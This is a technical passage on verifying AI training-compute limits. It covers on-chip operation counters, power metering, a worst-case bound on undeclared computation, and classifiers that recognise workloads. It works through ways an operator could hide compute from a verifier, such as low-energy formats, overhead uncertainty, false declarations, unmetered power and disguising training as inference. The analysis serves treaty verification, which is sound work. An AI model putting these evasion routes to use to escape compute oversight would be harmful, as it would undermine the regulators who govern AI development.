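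An operator could use data from outside the cluster to hide earlier computation, for instance by stopping a run and continuing it as a new one. The interlock would therefore record such data, and either an auditor would have to confirm its origin or the system would delay its use. If a run had to stop at 10^26 operations and could resume only after three months, reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months.

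The scheme handles double counting well, but it depends on each interlock already having a count of the operations its own chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking this count from performance counters, kernel code or power use. The interlock monitors the data entering and leaving the chip, not the arithmetic inside it, so an error in the local count would carry over into every log that includes that count.

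The logs also record hardware operations, so a regulator would have to subtract recomputation before comparing a total with the EU threshold. If a chip did undeclared work during the same session, the declared model's log would include those operations. This overcounting is safe for enforcing an upper limit on one model, but a verifier matching totals would not learn from it that a second model existed.

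### How soon trusted counting could be available

Ansari classes on-chip operation counting as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but lacks working prototypes. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. If development had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, widespread deployment would be complete between late 2031 and early 2034.

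Petrie and Aarne reach a similar figure for hardware built into the accelerator. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace older ones in the most advanced AI development, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Adding components to existing chips would be faster, and they aimed to have a system ready for large-scale use by 2027. Ansari's assessment makes that date look optimistic. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its data passed through an extra processor. Petrie and Aarne estimate only part of this loss. By their rough estimate, encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power.

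These estimates assume that the manufacturers cooperate and that new chips keep replacing old ones quickly. If a treaty slowed purchases of new chips, older chips would stay important for longer, and a verifier would have to rely on measurements from outside the chip.

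## Why power draw does not give an operation rate

The same power draw can correspond to very different operation rates, because the energy per operation can vary more than twentyfold on the same chip, and a chip draws power even when it calculates nothing. Power draw is still the measurement from outside a chip that is most directly linked to arithmetic, since every operation uses energy. Verifiers could also add meters to existing data centres without relying on the operator's software.

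### From switching circuits to watts

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula for the power of a digital chip:

P = αCV²f + static power

A chip represents bits by charging and discharging tiny circuits. The capacitance C is the total charge these circuits hold per volt, and V is the supply voltage. The activity factor α is the share of the capacitance that switches in a clock cycle, and f is the number of cycles per second. The chip uses αCV² of energy on switching in each cycle, so multiplying by f gives the switching power in watts. Static power is what the chip draws whether or not anything switches, including power lost to current leaking through its transistors.

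If the chip executes N operations per cycle, its operation rate is F = Nf. Replacing f with F/N gives

P = rF + P0, with r = α(C/N)V².

Here r is the energy per operation, and P0 combines static power with other overhead such as cooling and data links. The clock frequency no longer appears, because a faster clock raises the switching power and the operation rate in the same proportion. It still matters indirectly, since a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage.

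In the example cluster, the training run with full recomputation executes an average of 4.3 × 10^14 operations per second on each chip. Suppose each operation takes one picojoule (pJ, or 10^-12 joules) and the overhead is 100 watts. The chip then draws 432 + 100 = 532 watts. Other workloads would give the same reading:

| Workload | Energy per operation | Operations per second | Power per chip | Cluster total over 90 days |
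|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training run, 16-bit | 1 pJ | 4.3 × 10^14 | 532 W | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Similar work in an 8-bit format | 0.5 pJ | 8.6 × 10^14 | 532 W | 6.7 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit work with more memory traffic | 2 pJ | 2.2 × 10^14 | 532 W | 1.7 × 10^25 |

At every moment the verifier has one measurement and three unknowns: r, F and P0. Measuring for longer averages out random noise in the meter, but it doesn't separate the unknowns, because all three can change during the run.

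The verifier also can't find r by plotting power against operation rate for a variety of workloads, because each workload has its own r. Kimpson and colleagues tried this with ten sizes of matrix product on an Nvidia A100. Power rose almost linearly with operation rate for the sizes that kept the arithmetic circuits busy, but the points scattered much more widely when the other sizes were included. *CompPow* (2026), a study of power management inside GPUs, similarly reports a "good (yet loose) correlation" between how heavily matrix products use a chip's components and the power those components draw.

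### Numerical format and the values being multiplied

To find out how much r can vary, Kimpson and colleagues ran one matrix product on an A100 in 60 variants, combining five numerical formats, six kinds of input values and two memory arrangements. Every variant required the same number of operations. They divided the energy used by that number and got results from 0.79 to 19.5 pJ per operation, a factor of about 25. Changing one factor at a time had these effects:

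| Factor | Highest energy per operation relative to lowest |
|---|---|
| Numerical format | 13.5 |
| Values being multiplied | 1.88 |
| Where the chip keeps the data | 1.04 |
| Voltage | About 1.5 (estimated, not measured) |

Format matters most because longer numbers need wider circuits. The 32-bit products, which used the most energy, also ran on the A100's general-purpose circuits instead of its matrix units. Most arithmetic for large language models uses shorter formats, so a verifier would normally face a narrower range than the full set of results. Within the 16-bit FP16 format, the results still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, so confirming the format would leave the verifier with an uncertainty of about a factor of two.

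Much of that factor comes from the numbers being multiplied. A circuit uses switching energy when a bit changes, so multiplying a long series of identical numbers takes less energy than multiplying varied ones. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) found that an A100's power could vary by up to 67% for the same algorithm and matrix size. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the GPU in this test drew 67% more power with random values than with fixed ones and also ran about 4% slower. Together, these differences mean about 74% more energy per operation.

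The values in the matrices can affect a chip's speed as well as its power draw. *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (2024), by the programmer Horace He under his online name Chillee, includes code for testing this. The code times multiplications of the same size on matrices filled with random numbers, zeros, twos and other patterns. Multiplying predictable values uses less energy, so a chip that would otherwise reach its power limit can keep a higher clock speed.

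However, the speed does not always change. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse varied the distribution, placement and sparsity of the values. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports resulting power changes of almost 40%, and nearly constant running times in the main A100 tests. Those tests used a matrix size that avoided continual slowing at the power limit.

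Energy use probably varies less across ordinary AI data than these tests suggest. Kimpson and colleagues used normally distributed random numbers to imitate a real model's data, and these needed about as much energy as a pattern designed to flip as many bits as possible. The low results came from zeros, matrices with few distinct values and matrices with half their columns set to zero. An honest developer's training run would therefore usually be near the top of the energy range, unless the developer used sparsity. That helps a verifier estimate the energy of declared work whose data it has checked, but not the energy of undeclared work.

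### Voltage and the power limit

Energy per operation depends on the square of the voltage, so even small voltage changes affect it noticeably. Kimpson and colleagues could not set the clock on their chips, and the chips' own control kept it within about 3% during the main tests. Their factor of 1.5 assumes that the voltage can move 10% above or below normal, since (1.1/0.9)² is about 1.5.

*Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements on a newer chip, Nvidia's B200. Its voltage is nearly flat at low clock speeds and climbs steeply near the maximum. Slowing a chip slightly from its top speed can therefore save a lot of energy per operation, but slowing it further saves little more.

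Multiplying large matrices often pushes chips to their power limit, which is about 1,000 watts for the B200. The chip then lowers its clock and voltage to stay within the limit. Liu and colleagues wrote a program for multiplying large matrices that used 5.6% less energy than the best version in Nvidia's library and ran 5.2% faster. At the limit, a meter would show about 1,000 watts for both programs, although one executed operations about 5% faster. On the example cluster, 5% of the hardware operations is 1.7 × 10^24, more than the draft treaty's prohibition level.

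Power draw also levels off when chips serve users. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power measurements from language models, finds that once a chip is fully occupied, extra requests lengthen the work but do not raise power draw. At that point duration is more informative than power draw, but it still does not show how much arithmetic each request required.

### Memory traffic

Moving a number can take more energy than multiplying it. The matrix products that Kimpson and colleagues tested reuse each number many times, so fetching data from main memory instead of the chip's cache made only a 4% difference. They expect the effect to be much larger for programs that use each number only a few times.

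Even efficient matrix products use a good deal of energy to move data. Liu and colleagues attribute 17.9% of the energy used by PyTorch's default program on a B200 to data movement. Most of this went to transfers within and between the two halves of the chip, and only 3.8% of the total went to reading the main memory. Their own program reduced the share to 12.6% by reusing data more. The transfers did not noticeably slow the original program, because they happened while the chip was calculating, so a count of busy cycles would not reveal the energy they used.

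Single-user decode is the extreme case. If a chip draws 300 watts (an assumed figure) for its 3 × 10^12 operations per second, each operation takes 100 pJ, including overhead. The example training run takes 1.23 pJ on the same basis. A verifier who applied the training figure to this chip would overestimate its operation rate by a factor of about 80. An operator can narrow this gap by serving many users together, but the verifier would need to know how many.

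### Idle power, temperature and cooling

P0 isn't constant either. Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 in several states with no workload running. It drew 62.9 watts before any program had prepared it for work and up to 96.2 watts just after a heavy calculation. Its draw then fell to 76.5 watts over the next few measurements as the chip settled.

For the example run, mistaking one of these states for the other would shift the estimate by 2.6 × 10^24 operations, or about 8%. A verifier could reduce this error by measuring idle power on site, but a chip is never idle in the middle of a training run, so the verifier must partly infer its P0 at that time.

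Temperature affects both terms of the formula. Hotter transistors leak more current, which raises P0, and chips may change their clock and voltage to stay within their limits. Willison (2024) quotes an account of training Llama 3 405B in which throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because higher midday temperatures affected the chips' voltage and clock. On the example cluster, 2% would be about 6.7 × 10^23 operations. This is one of the smaller effects, and the verifier could partly correct for it with a temperature record.

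Cooling inside the server can raise the power reading without any change in the arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues include cooling in P0 but do not measure it separately. They also reject subtracting a known baseline, because the operator controls the fans, clocks and idle states.

### Converting energy into operations

Baker and colleagues propose to estimate the chips' total operations from power with the formula

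hardware operations = ∫ P(t) × η(t) dt,

where P(t) is the power at time t and η(t) is the energy efficiency at that time. For the units to work, efficiency has to be in operations per joule, which is the same as operations per second per watt. If a source gives joules per operation instead, the verifier has to divide by that figure.

The formula itself is correct, but η is not simply 1/r, because P includes overhead. In the notation of Kimpson and colleagues,

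η = F / (rF + P0).

Efficiency therefore depends on the operation rate, which is what the verifier wants to find. The example chip executes 8.1 × 10^11 operations per joule at its normal rate. At half that rate, it draws 316 watts and executes only 6.8 × 10^11 operations per joule, even if r and P0 stay the same. A verifier who measured efficiency at the normal rate and applied it to a period at half that rate would overestimate the operations by 19%.

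The A100 measurements show the same difference between average and additional energy. For 8-bit products of zeros, which took the least energy, dividing total energy by the number of operations gave 0.79 pJ per operation. When Kimpson and colleagues instead added more of these products to a fixed ten-second period and measured the rise in total energy, each additional operation took only 0.53 pJ. The other 0.26 pJ was energy the chip would have used anyway.

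A verifier could measure the efficiency of declared work by running a sample on its own chips. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s of the same model, the results agreed within 2–3%. A 3% error in the example cluster's operation count would still be about 10^24 operations.

Figures from one kind of chip do not apply to another. In tests with a 14-billion-parameter model, *LLM-PowerTrace* found that four A100s took 5.3 seconds to complete a batch of requests. Four H100s took 2.8 seconds and drew about 1.5 times the power, so they used about a fifth less energy per batch.

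Predicting energy from known activity is much easier than inferring activity from energy. Liu and colleagues built a model that predicts the energy of a matrix product on a B200 from counts of arithmetic operations and data transfers inside the chip. Its average error is 0.69%, and they put the errors of earlier models at 7–36%. A verifier that already had trustworthy counts would hardly need the power reading to estimate operations, so the model would be more useful for checking whether a detailed declaration is consistent with the energy used.

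### How accurate the meter is

The calculations so far have assumed a perfect meter, but most published GPU power measurements come from a sensor on the chip's circuit board. The sensor measures the voltage across a small resistor that the current passes through. Yang, Adámek and Armour (*Part-time Power Measurements*, 2023) examined this sensor on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and compared its readings on some of them with those of an external meter.

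Nvidia documented its power readings as accurate to within 5 watts. Yang and colleagues found that the error was usually within 5% of the reading, or up to 35 watts on a chip drawing 700. Each sensor had its own nearly constant bias, so comparisons between programs on the same chip were more reliable than comparisons between chips.

Across 10,000 chips, these biases might largely cancel out, but Yang and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed. If all the sensors in the example cluster read 5% too high, the verifier would overestimate power draw by 27 watts per chip. Because the calculation keeps the overhead fixed, the estimated operation count would rise by about 6%, or 2.1 × 10^24 operations.

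The sensors also miss part of what happens. On the GPUs that Yang and colleagues tested, the built-in readings worked as follows:

| Chip | New reading every | Time covered by each reading |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, "instant" reading | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, default reading | 100 ms | 1 second |

For a test load that repeated every 100 milliseconds on an A100, the errors in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short pauses that shifted the load relative to the sensor's schedule reduced this to below 5%. Over 90 days of ordinary training, most of the sampling error should average out because the steps are unlikely to stay aligned with the sensor, but the constant bias would remain.

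These tests stopped at the H100's generation, so they do not cover the chips in the newest clusters. Newer work avoids some of the sampling problems but does not establish how accurate the readings are. Kimpson and colleagues used a counter on the A100 that adds up energy continuously. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for that counter, so they assumed the 5% that Nvidia gives for power readings on much older chips. On the B200, the chip's performance counters changed the power draw, so Liu and colleagues measured power with the counters switched off and collected the activity counts in a separate run. A verifier who wants both kinds of evidence from the same run would have to allow for this interference.

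An external meter does not depend on the operator's chips or software, but it still has errors. Yang and colleagues used a meter that took 5,000 readings per second, but its current readings were rated as accurate only to within half an ampere. At a load of 12.5 amperes and 12 volts, that is 4% of the reading. The meter also did not measure one supply line that can carry up to 10 watts.

### Metering a server or a building

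The further a meter is from the chip, the more unrelated power it measures. A meter on a server's supply also measures power used by the main processor, memory and fans, and power lost in converting the voltage. A building meter may also measure power used by network equipment, lighting, pumps and air conditioning. Kimpson and colleagues expect conversion and cooling to increase the uncertainty in P0, but they give no figure for either and leave the calculation for a whole facility to future work.

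The chips in the example cluster draw 5.3 megawatts in total. Suppose everything else in the building adds 40%, or 2.1 megawatts, and the verifier knows this extra amount to within 10%. The remaining uncertainty is then about 21 watts per chip, equivalent to 1.7 × 10^24 operations over 90 days. Separate meters for cooling and networking could reduce this uncertainty.

A building meter also combines the power draw of all the chips. The same total could come from every chip running at a moderate rate or from some running at full speed while others wait, and the two cases may involve different numbers of operations. Meters on individual servers would narrow the possibilities but not eliminate the ambiguity, because a server usually contains several chips.

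### Estimating training operations on two V100s

Despite these difficulties, power can give a useful estimate when the workloads are similar. In 2026, a researcher supported by the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory tested this on two linked Nvidia V100s. The estimator had no access to the training code. It used power readings taken twice per second by the chips' built-in sensors, along with the chips' memory activity and the number of bytes they exchanged.

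The researcher wrote a script that trained small language models on random tokens and varied their width, depth, sequence length, batch size and other settings. The test kept the 88 of 91 configurations whose GPU utilisation averaged above 80%. Each ran ten times. The researcher compared the estimates with operation counts from PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode*.

The basic estimator used the formula

operations = (energy above idle − memory energy − link energy − fixed overhead × time) / energy per operation.

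Two-thirds of the configurations served to fit the constants in this formula, and the remaining third served to test it. The researcher repeated this with 200 random divisions, so that every configuration was tested on constants fitted without it. The median errors, applied to the example run's 2.52 × 10^25 model operations, would be:

| Estimator | Median error | Equivalent error for the example run |
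|---|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and link traffic | 15.1% | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Power and memory activity | 15.1% | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Power alone | 12.9% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Small neural network | 10.4% | 2.6 × 10^24 |

The researcher had expected the additional signals to help, but power alone did better. A likely reason is that memory activity is a poor measure of the data moved. The estimator converted memory activity into bytes by assuming that memory transferred data at its maximum speed whenever it was active.

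The neural network had two layers of 32 units and used all three signals, the duration of the run and ratios between the measurements. Its lower error therefore doesn't show that power alone is sufficient. The result for power alone comes only from the simpler formula.

A median also doesn't show how large some of the errors are. The three-signal formula was off by more than 20% for many configurations. If a cluster ran hundreds of different jobs, overestimates and underestimates might partly cancel out. But the example operator's declaration consists mostly of one large run, so an error specific to that run's design would affect most of the total.

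### What small synthetic runs can show

The V100 results are consistent with the wide range that Kimpson and colleagues measured. All the training runs used FP16, the same two chips and the same script, and all kept the chips busy. This held the largest sources of variation nearly constant, so the estimator only had to fit an average energy per operation and a correction for overhead. That average worked reasonably well for new settings of a familiar workload.

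Training on random tokens does not change the operation count, but it may affect the energy used, because the model's values could follow different patterns from those of a model trained on real text. The models were also small enough for each V100 to hold a full copy. A large model divided among thousands of chips spends more time exchanging data and waiting, and its developer may use recomputation. An estimator fitted to model operations in runs without recomputation could overestimate them by up to a third in a run with full recomputation.

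The age of the chips also limits the conclusions. FP16 was the shortest format available on the V100s, so the experiment could not test a switch to an 8-bit format or show how the estimator would perform on newer chips with higher power limits and more complex memory. Repeating the experiment on current hardware, with external meters and real training code, would answer much of this. The researcher likewise proposes using newer chips, and also more of them.

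The same researcher then tested the estimator on deliberately atypical workloads. The median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% below the number of operations the chips had performed. The researcher designed both the estimator and these tests, so an independent team might find larger errors. On the example run, a 41% underestimate would miss about 1.0 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the EU threshold.

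## How much undeclared computation a power reading leaves possible

An experiment can find bad cases, such as the 41% underestimate on the V100s, but it can't rule out worse ones. Kimpson and colleagues therefore assume the operator controls everything except the meter, and calculate the maximum number of undeclared operations the chips could have executed while using no more energy than the declared work alone might have needed.

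β is the largest undeclared computation consistent with the power reading, divided by the machine's capacity in the declared format. The example cluster has a 16-bit capacity of 7.8 × 10^25 operations over 90 days. If β were 0.1, the reading would be consistent with up to 7.8 × 10^24 undeclared operations. This count covers all operations the hardware performs, including repeated ones, because those use energy too.

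### The energy limit

The energy that the chips use over the whole period has three parts:

E = r_dec × C_dec + r_cov × C_cov + E0

C_dec is the number of declared operations and C_cov the number of undeclared ("covert") ones. Each r is the average energy per operation of that kind, and E0 is the overhead energy. The verifier measures E, takes C_dec from the declaration, and knows only a range of possible values for the rest.

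The verifier can object only if E exceeds the most energy the declared work could explain, which is r_hi × C_dec plus the highest possible overhead. Here r_hi and r_lo are the top and bottom of the range for declared work. A low reading raises no suspicion, because undeclared work can only add energy.

The room for undeclared work is largest if the declared work and the overhead actually used as little energy as their ranges allow. The gap between the most and the least they could have used is energy that the verifier cannot attribute. Dividing it by r_cov, now the lowest possible energy per undeclared operation, gives the largest number of operations it could have powered:

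C_cov ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) × C_dec + ΔE0] / r_cov

ΔE0 is the width of the overhead range. Dividing by the capacity C_max, and writing h for the share of capacity that the declared work fills, gives

energy limit = h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE0/(r_cov × C_max).

The limit grows with h because each declared operation adds uncertainty about energy use. Longer monitoring doesn't lower the limit, because doubling the time doubles both the uncertain overhead energy and the capacity.

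### The capacity limit

Undeclared work also needs time on the chips. Declared work that fills a share h of capacity takes up at least that share of the time, so at most 1 − h is left. If the undeclared work uses a format that runs γ times as fast,

capacity limit = γ(1 − h).

β is the smaller of the two limits. Suppose that declared FP16 work fills half the capacity (h = 1/2) and that the undeclared work is in INT8, which has twice the peak rate on an A100 (γ = 2). The capacity limit is then 2 × 1/2 = 1. In the remaining half of the time, the chips could execute as many INT8 operations as they could FP16 operations in the whole period. With h at 40%, the limit would be 1.2. β can exceed 1 because it divides operations in a fast format by the capacity in a slower one.

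As h rises, the energy limit rises and the capacity limit falls. β is therefore highest where the two limits meet, and it falls to zero when the declared work uses all the capacity. The operator decides how much work to declare, so Kimpson and colleagues report the highest value over all h.

### The A100 measurements

Kimpson and colleagues used their measured FP16 range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ for the energy per declared operation. They estimated the overhead by measuring the idle chip's power five times in each of five states and allowing for a meter error of 5%. The resulting range was 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a width of 41.2 watts.

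Kimpson and colleagues estimated the energy per undeclared operation from their ten-second test, in which each added operation used an extra 0.53 pJ in INT8 and 0.77 pJ in FP16. In the formula, they used the lower confidence limits, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ, which makes β slightly larger.

The A100 has a peak rate of 312 trillion FP16 operations per second. For undeclared INT8 work, the energy limit is therefore

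h × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 41.2/(0.51 × 312) = 2.14h + 0.26.

At h = 1/2 this comes to 1.33, which is above the capacity limit of 1, so β is 1. The two limits are equal at h = 0.42, where β reaches its worst case of 1.16.

This value assumes that the verifier has confirmed the declared format. If the verifier had to allow for the full measured range of 0.79 to 19.5 pJ, the same formula would give about 1.9, and the power reading would rule out almost no undeclared computation.

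β also depends on published peak rates. In practice, the INT8 program ran only 1.25 times as fast as the FP16 program, and using the measured speeds for both lowers β to 0.91. The capacity in β's denominator also shrinks, so the number of undeclared operations falls by nearly 40%.

### How much of the limit is real

The formula assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the undeclared work all take their least favourable values at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. To test this, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair executed the same declared operations and used about the same total energy, but one also executed undeclared work. The largest amount of undeclared work that passed the energy test was 0.41 of capacity, when declared work filled 21.6%. For that share of declared work, the formula gives a maximum of 0.72. The true worst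 case for this chip is therefore at least 0.41, and at most 1.16 if the measured ranges are wide enough.

Most of the difference between 0.41 and 0.72 seems to come from the overhead. Without the 0.26 for overhead, the formula would give 0.46, close to the 0.41 achieved in the test. The formula's allowance for uncertainty about the energy of declared work is therefore quite realistic, but nobody has yet shown that an operator could use the whole overhead allowance.

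However, the undeclared work in the test took only 0.54 pJ per operation, about the same as multiplying zeros, so it probably calculated nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues also measured parts of a real language model, which took at least 2.53 pJ per operation. At that rate, the same energy would have powered undeclared work using only about 9% of capacity.

There are also reasons to think 1.16 is too low. The measured ranges leave out most of the effect of voltage, which Kimpson and colleagues estimate changes the energy per operation by a factor of 1.5. If that is right, and the effect widened both ranges evenly in each direction, β would rise to about 1.5. Some newer chips also have 4-bit formats that run about four times as fast as 16-bit ones, so the capacity limit could be twice as high.

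### What further knowledge achieves

Kimpson and colleagues then add knowledge or assumptions one at a time. Each row keeps the conditions above it, and the last column applies the result to the example cluster:

| Added condition | Change in the formula | β | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in FP16 | Its energy range is 1.10–2.19 pJ | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| The verifier observes the clock and memory use and re-executes the declared work | The range narrows to a width of 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
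| The undeclared work resembles the measured parts of a language model | r_cov rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| The chips are never cold | The overhead range narrows from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

Re-execution helps because the verifier can measure how much energy the declared work uses with its actual data. But this measurement applies to the operator's chips only if they ran at a known clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that if the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, β would stay near 1 even after re-execution. They give no separate value for observing the clock, because they could not measure the effect of doing so and no verifier can yet observe the clock reliably. An antenna near the chips might pick up the clock frequency, and the verifier could then work out the voltage from the chip's known settings.

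The 0.05 pJ figure also assumes that the verifier's hardware closely matches the operator's. It is slightly more than the spread of 0.02–0.04 pJ between A100s of the same model. At 0.2 pJ, which might be more realistic for chips from different manufacturers, β would be about 0.54.

The largest remaining reduction comes from assuming that the undeclared work, which the verifier cannot observe, takes as much energy per operation as running a real model. Kimpson and colleagues converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, to INT8 and ran it on real text. Two versions took 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per additional operation. The assumption is sensible because a violator has no reason to multiply zeros, but other useful work might take less energy. Without re-execution or a known clock, the assumption alone would lower β from 1.16 to about 0.40, nearly as much as re-execution does.

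Kimpson and colleagues also consider undeclared work that uses FP16, because they don't regard INT8 as a viable format for training a leading model from scratch. Assuming FP16 lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 after re-execution. The argument is weaker for newer chips, on which developers have trained large models in FP8.

At the strictest level, about 70% of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead on site could halve β to 0.030, which would still leave room for 2.3 × 10^24 undeclared operations on the example cluster.

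### A small share of a large cluster

Treaty limits are fixed numbers of operations, while β is a share of capacity, so the table shows what the three main values of β would amount to in operations for the example cluster over 90 days. These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that measurements on single A100s also hold for 10,000 newer chips. Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a bound for a whole facility.

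| β | Undeclared operations | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^24 | Cluster size at which they reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 (calculated worst case) | 9.0 × 10^25 | 9 times | 90 times | 110 chips |
| 0.41 (demonstrated) | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 310 chips |
| 0.059 (strictest conditions) | 4.6 × 10^24 | 0.46 times | 4.6 times | 2,200 chips |

Even under the strictest conditions, the power reading would allow enough undeclared computation for more than four training runs at the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. That is also enough for one run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which they put at 3 × 10^24 operations.

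The example operator's declared computation is close to the worst case of 42% of capacity, since its training run fills 43% with full recomputation. Using 43% instead would lower the first value in the table only to 8.8 × 10^25 operations and the last only to 3.7 × 10^24.

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would prohibit training above a fixed number of operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24, Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25, and two others at 10^27. The example cluster could not reach 10^27 operations in 90 days even in an 8-bit format, so checking that limit requires no power reading. Ruling out a run of 10^25 operations requires β below 0.13, which the strictest conditions achieve. Ruling out a run of 10^24 requires β below 0.013.

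Scher and colleagues would also prohibit more than 10^23 operations of further training on models that exist when the agreement takes effect. That limit would require a β of about 0.0013. MIRI names algorithmic progress as one of the considerations behind its thresholds. If negotiators lowered the limits because developers had learned to train good models with less computation, the required β would fall in proportion.

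Larger clusters leave room for more undeclared computation. With 100,000 chips, the last value in the table would rise to 4.6 × 10^25 operations, well above even the 10^25 limit. Looking at shorter periods would not help, because an operator could spread one training run over many of them.

The verifier could tighten the limit by accounting for how fast real work runs. The capacity limit assumes that the declared training ran at the chips' full peak rate and left 57% of the time free. The highest HFU in the 2022 tests by Korthikanti and colleagues was also 57%. If neither the declared nor the undeclared work could exceed that level, the capacity limit for the example would be 2 × (0.57 − 0.43), or 0.28. That is about 2 × 10^25 operations, less than a quarter of the original figure but still twice the 10^25 limit. Kimpson and colleagues leave a full joint analysis of time and energy to future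 work.

### Typical errors and worst cases

A β above 1 is consistent with the V100 experiment in *FLOP Around and Find Out*, where the best estimator had a median error of 10.4%. That error applies to training runs similar to those used to fit the estimator, while β covers any combination of formats, values and overhead within the measured ranges, however unusual. The estimate is good as long as the workload is ordinary, but the verifier needs the meter most when the workload may be unusual.

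The denominators also differ. The estimator's error is a share of the operations the run required, while β is a share of the operations the chips could have executed. The 41% underestimate in the V100 experiment and the 0.41 that Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated therefore measure different quantities, even though the numbers match.

A typical error that is small as a percentage may still be too large for a fixed limit. For the example run, an error of 10.4% of the operations is more than two and a half times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24.

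Energy predictions have errors of this size even when the work is known. *Wattchmen* (2026), a method for modelling the energy use of GPUs, had average errors of 11% on A100s and 12% on H100s. On a chip drawing 532 watts, 11% is about 59 watts. At one picojoule per operation, that is enough for roughly 4.5 × 10^24 operations on the example cluster if the errors all go in the same direction. Errors that vary at random between jobs would partly cancel out, but they would cancel little on a cluster that spends most of its time on one large run.

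### A trusted meter and an honest declaration

All values of β hold only if the meter is accurate and nobody can falsify its readings. Kimpson and colleagues did not test either condition, since they used the chip's own energy counter as a laboratory instrument. A verifier would install an external meter, which would also measure the power used for cooling and lost in power conversion. If these widened the overhead range by another 20 watts per chip, the strictest β would rise from 0.059 to 0.084.

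The meter also has to measure all the electricity that reaches the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators and compare the readings with the cooling equipment and the heat the building gives off. The chips in the example cluster draw 5.3 megawatts. An unmetered supply equal to 5% of that could power about 2 × 10^24 operations at one picojoule each, twice the limit in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues.

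A few standard meters are enough for a building, but their readings include the power used by a lot of unrelated equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that measuring each chip separately might require engineers to redesign the servers and insert a device between every chip and its power supply. They propose letting the operator inspect a random sample of the meters for unauthorised functions. Inspectors would read the records on site under the operator's supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do with its instruments.

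The calculation also assumes that the declared work really ran, which a power meter can't confirm and the verifier has to check separately, for instance by re-execution. If the work never ran, all the energy that the verifier had set aside for it would be available for undeclared work, not just the uncertain part. For a false declaration that supposedly filled 43% of capacity, the energy limit would be

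0.43 × 2.19/0.51 + 0.26 = 2.1.

This is more than the chips could execute in INT8 even if they did nothing else. The power reading therefore does not rule out that the operator used the entire cluster for undeclared work.

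## Recognising declared work by its physical signature

In option C of Baker and colleagues, the verifier counts active chip-hours, as in option A, and treats each one as explained if the sensors detect the physical signature expected from a declared workload, such as a pattern over time in the power draw or in the data entering and leaving the chip. The verifier doesn't have to estimate an operation rate, MFU or recomputation.

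### Classifiers and signature checks

One way to recognise workloads is to train a classifier on labelled recordings of permitted and prohibited work, so that it can sort new recordings into these categories. Scher and Thiergart doubt this would work against a hostile state, because the verifier's examples would come from its own chips and software, which may differ from the operator's. They also think an operator could make training resemble inference by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20%.

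Their alternative starts with temporary access to the operator's code. An inspector confirms that the chips are running permitted work, such as inference with an approved model, and records the sensor readings at the same time. After that, the verifier needs only the sensors, whose new readings it compares with the recording. The inspector reviews the code again if the new readings differ too much from the recording or if the operator changes its main workloads.

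Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, calls this a signature check. The check learns only from declared work and needs no examples of prohibited work. Kimpson also expects it to be harder to evade, because undeclared work would have to resemble a specific declared workload, not just look unlike training.

The drawback is that inspectors need access to the code, which Scher and Thiergart write could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. They suggest using inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. Even then, inspectors may find it hard to be sure that the chips are running the code they are shown.

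Baker and colleagues would instead record the expected signatures on similar chips in a cluster that the verifier trusts, or derive them by modelling the workload. Either method keeps the operator from interfering with the recording, but the signature must then also be valid for the operator's chips.

### How well classifiers recognise training

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of training and inference with 17 open language models and of 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting. Their classifier labelled each recording as training, inference or non-AI. It was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training data, whereas always choosing the most common label would have been right 55% of the time.

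The clearest sign of training was the step in which the chip adjusts the model's weights, which never happens during inference. This step mostly moves data, so the current becomes quieter and its pattern changes. However, all the inference recordings were of prefill-style passes, so the 97% figure does not cover decode, the phase in which a chip generates text.

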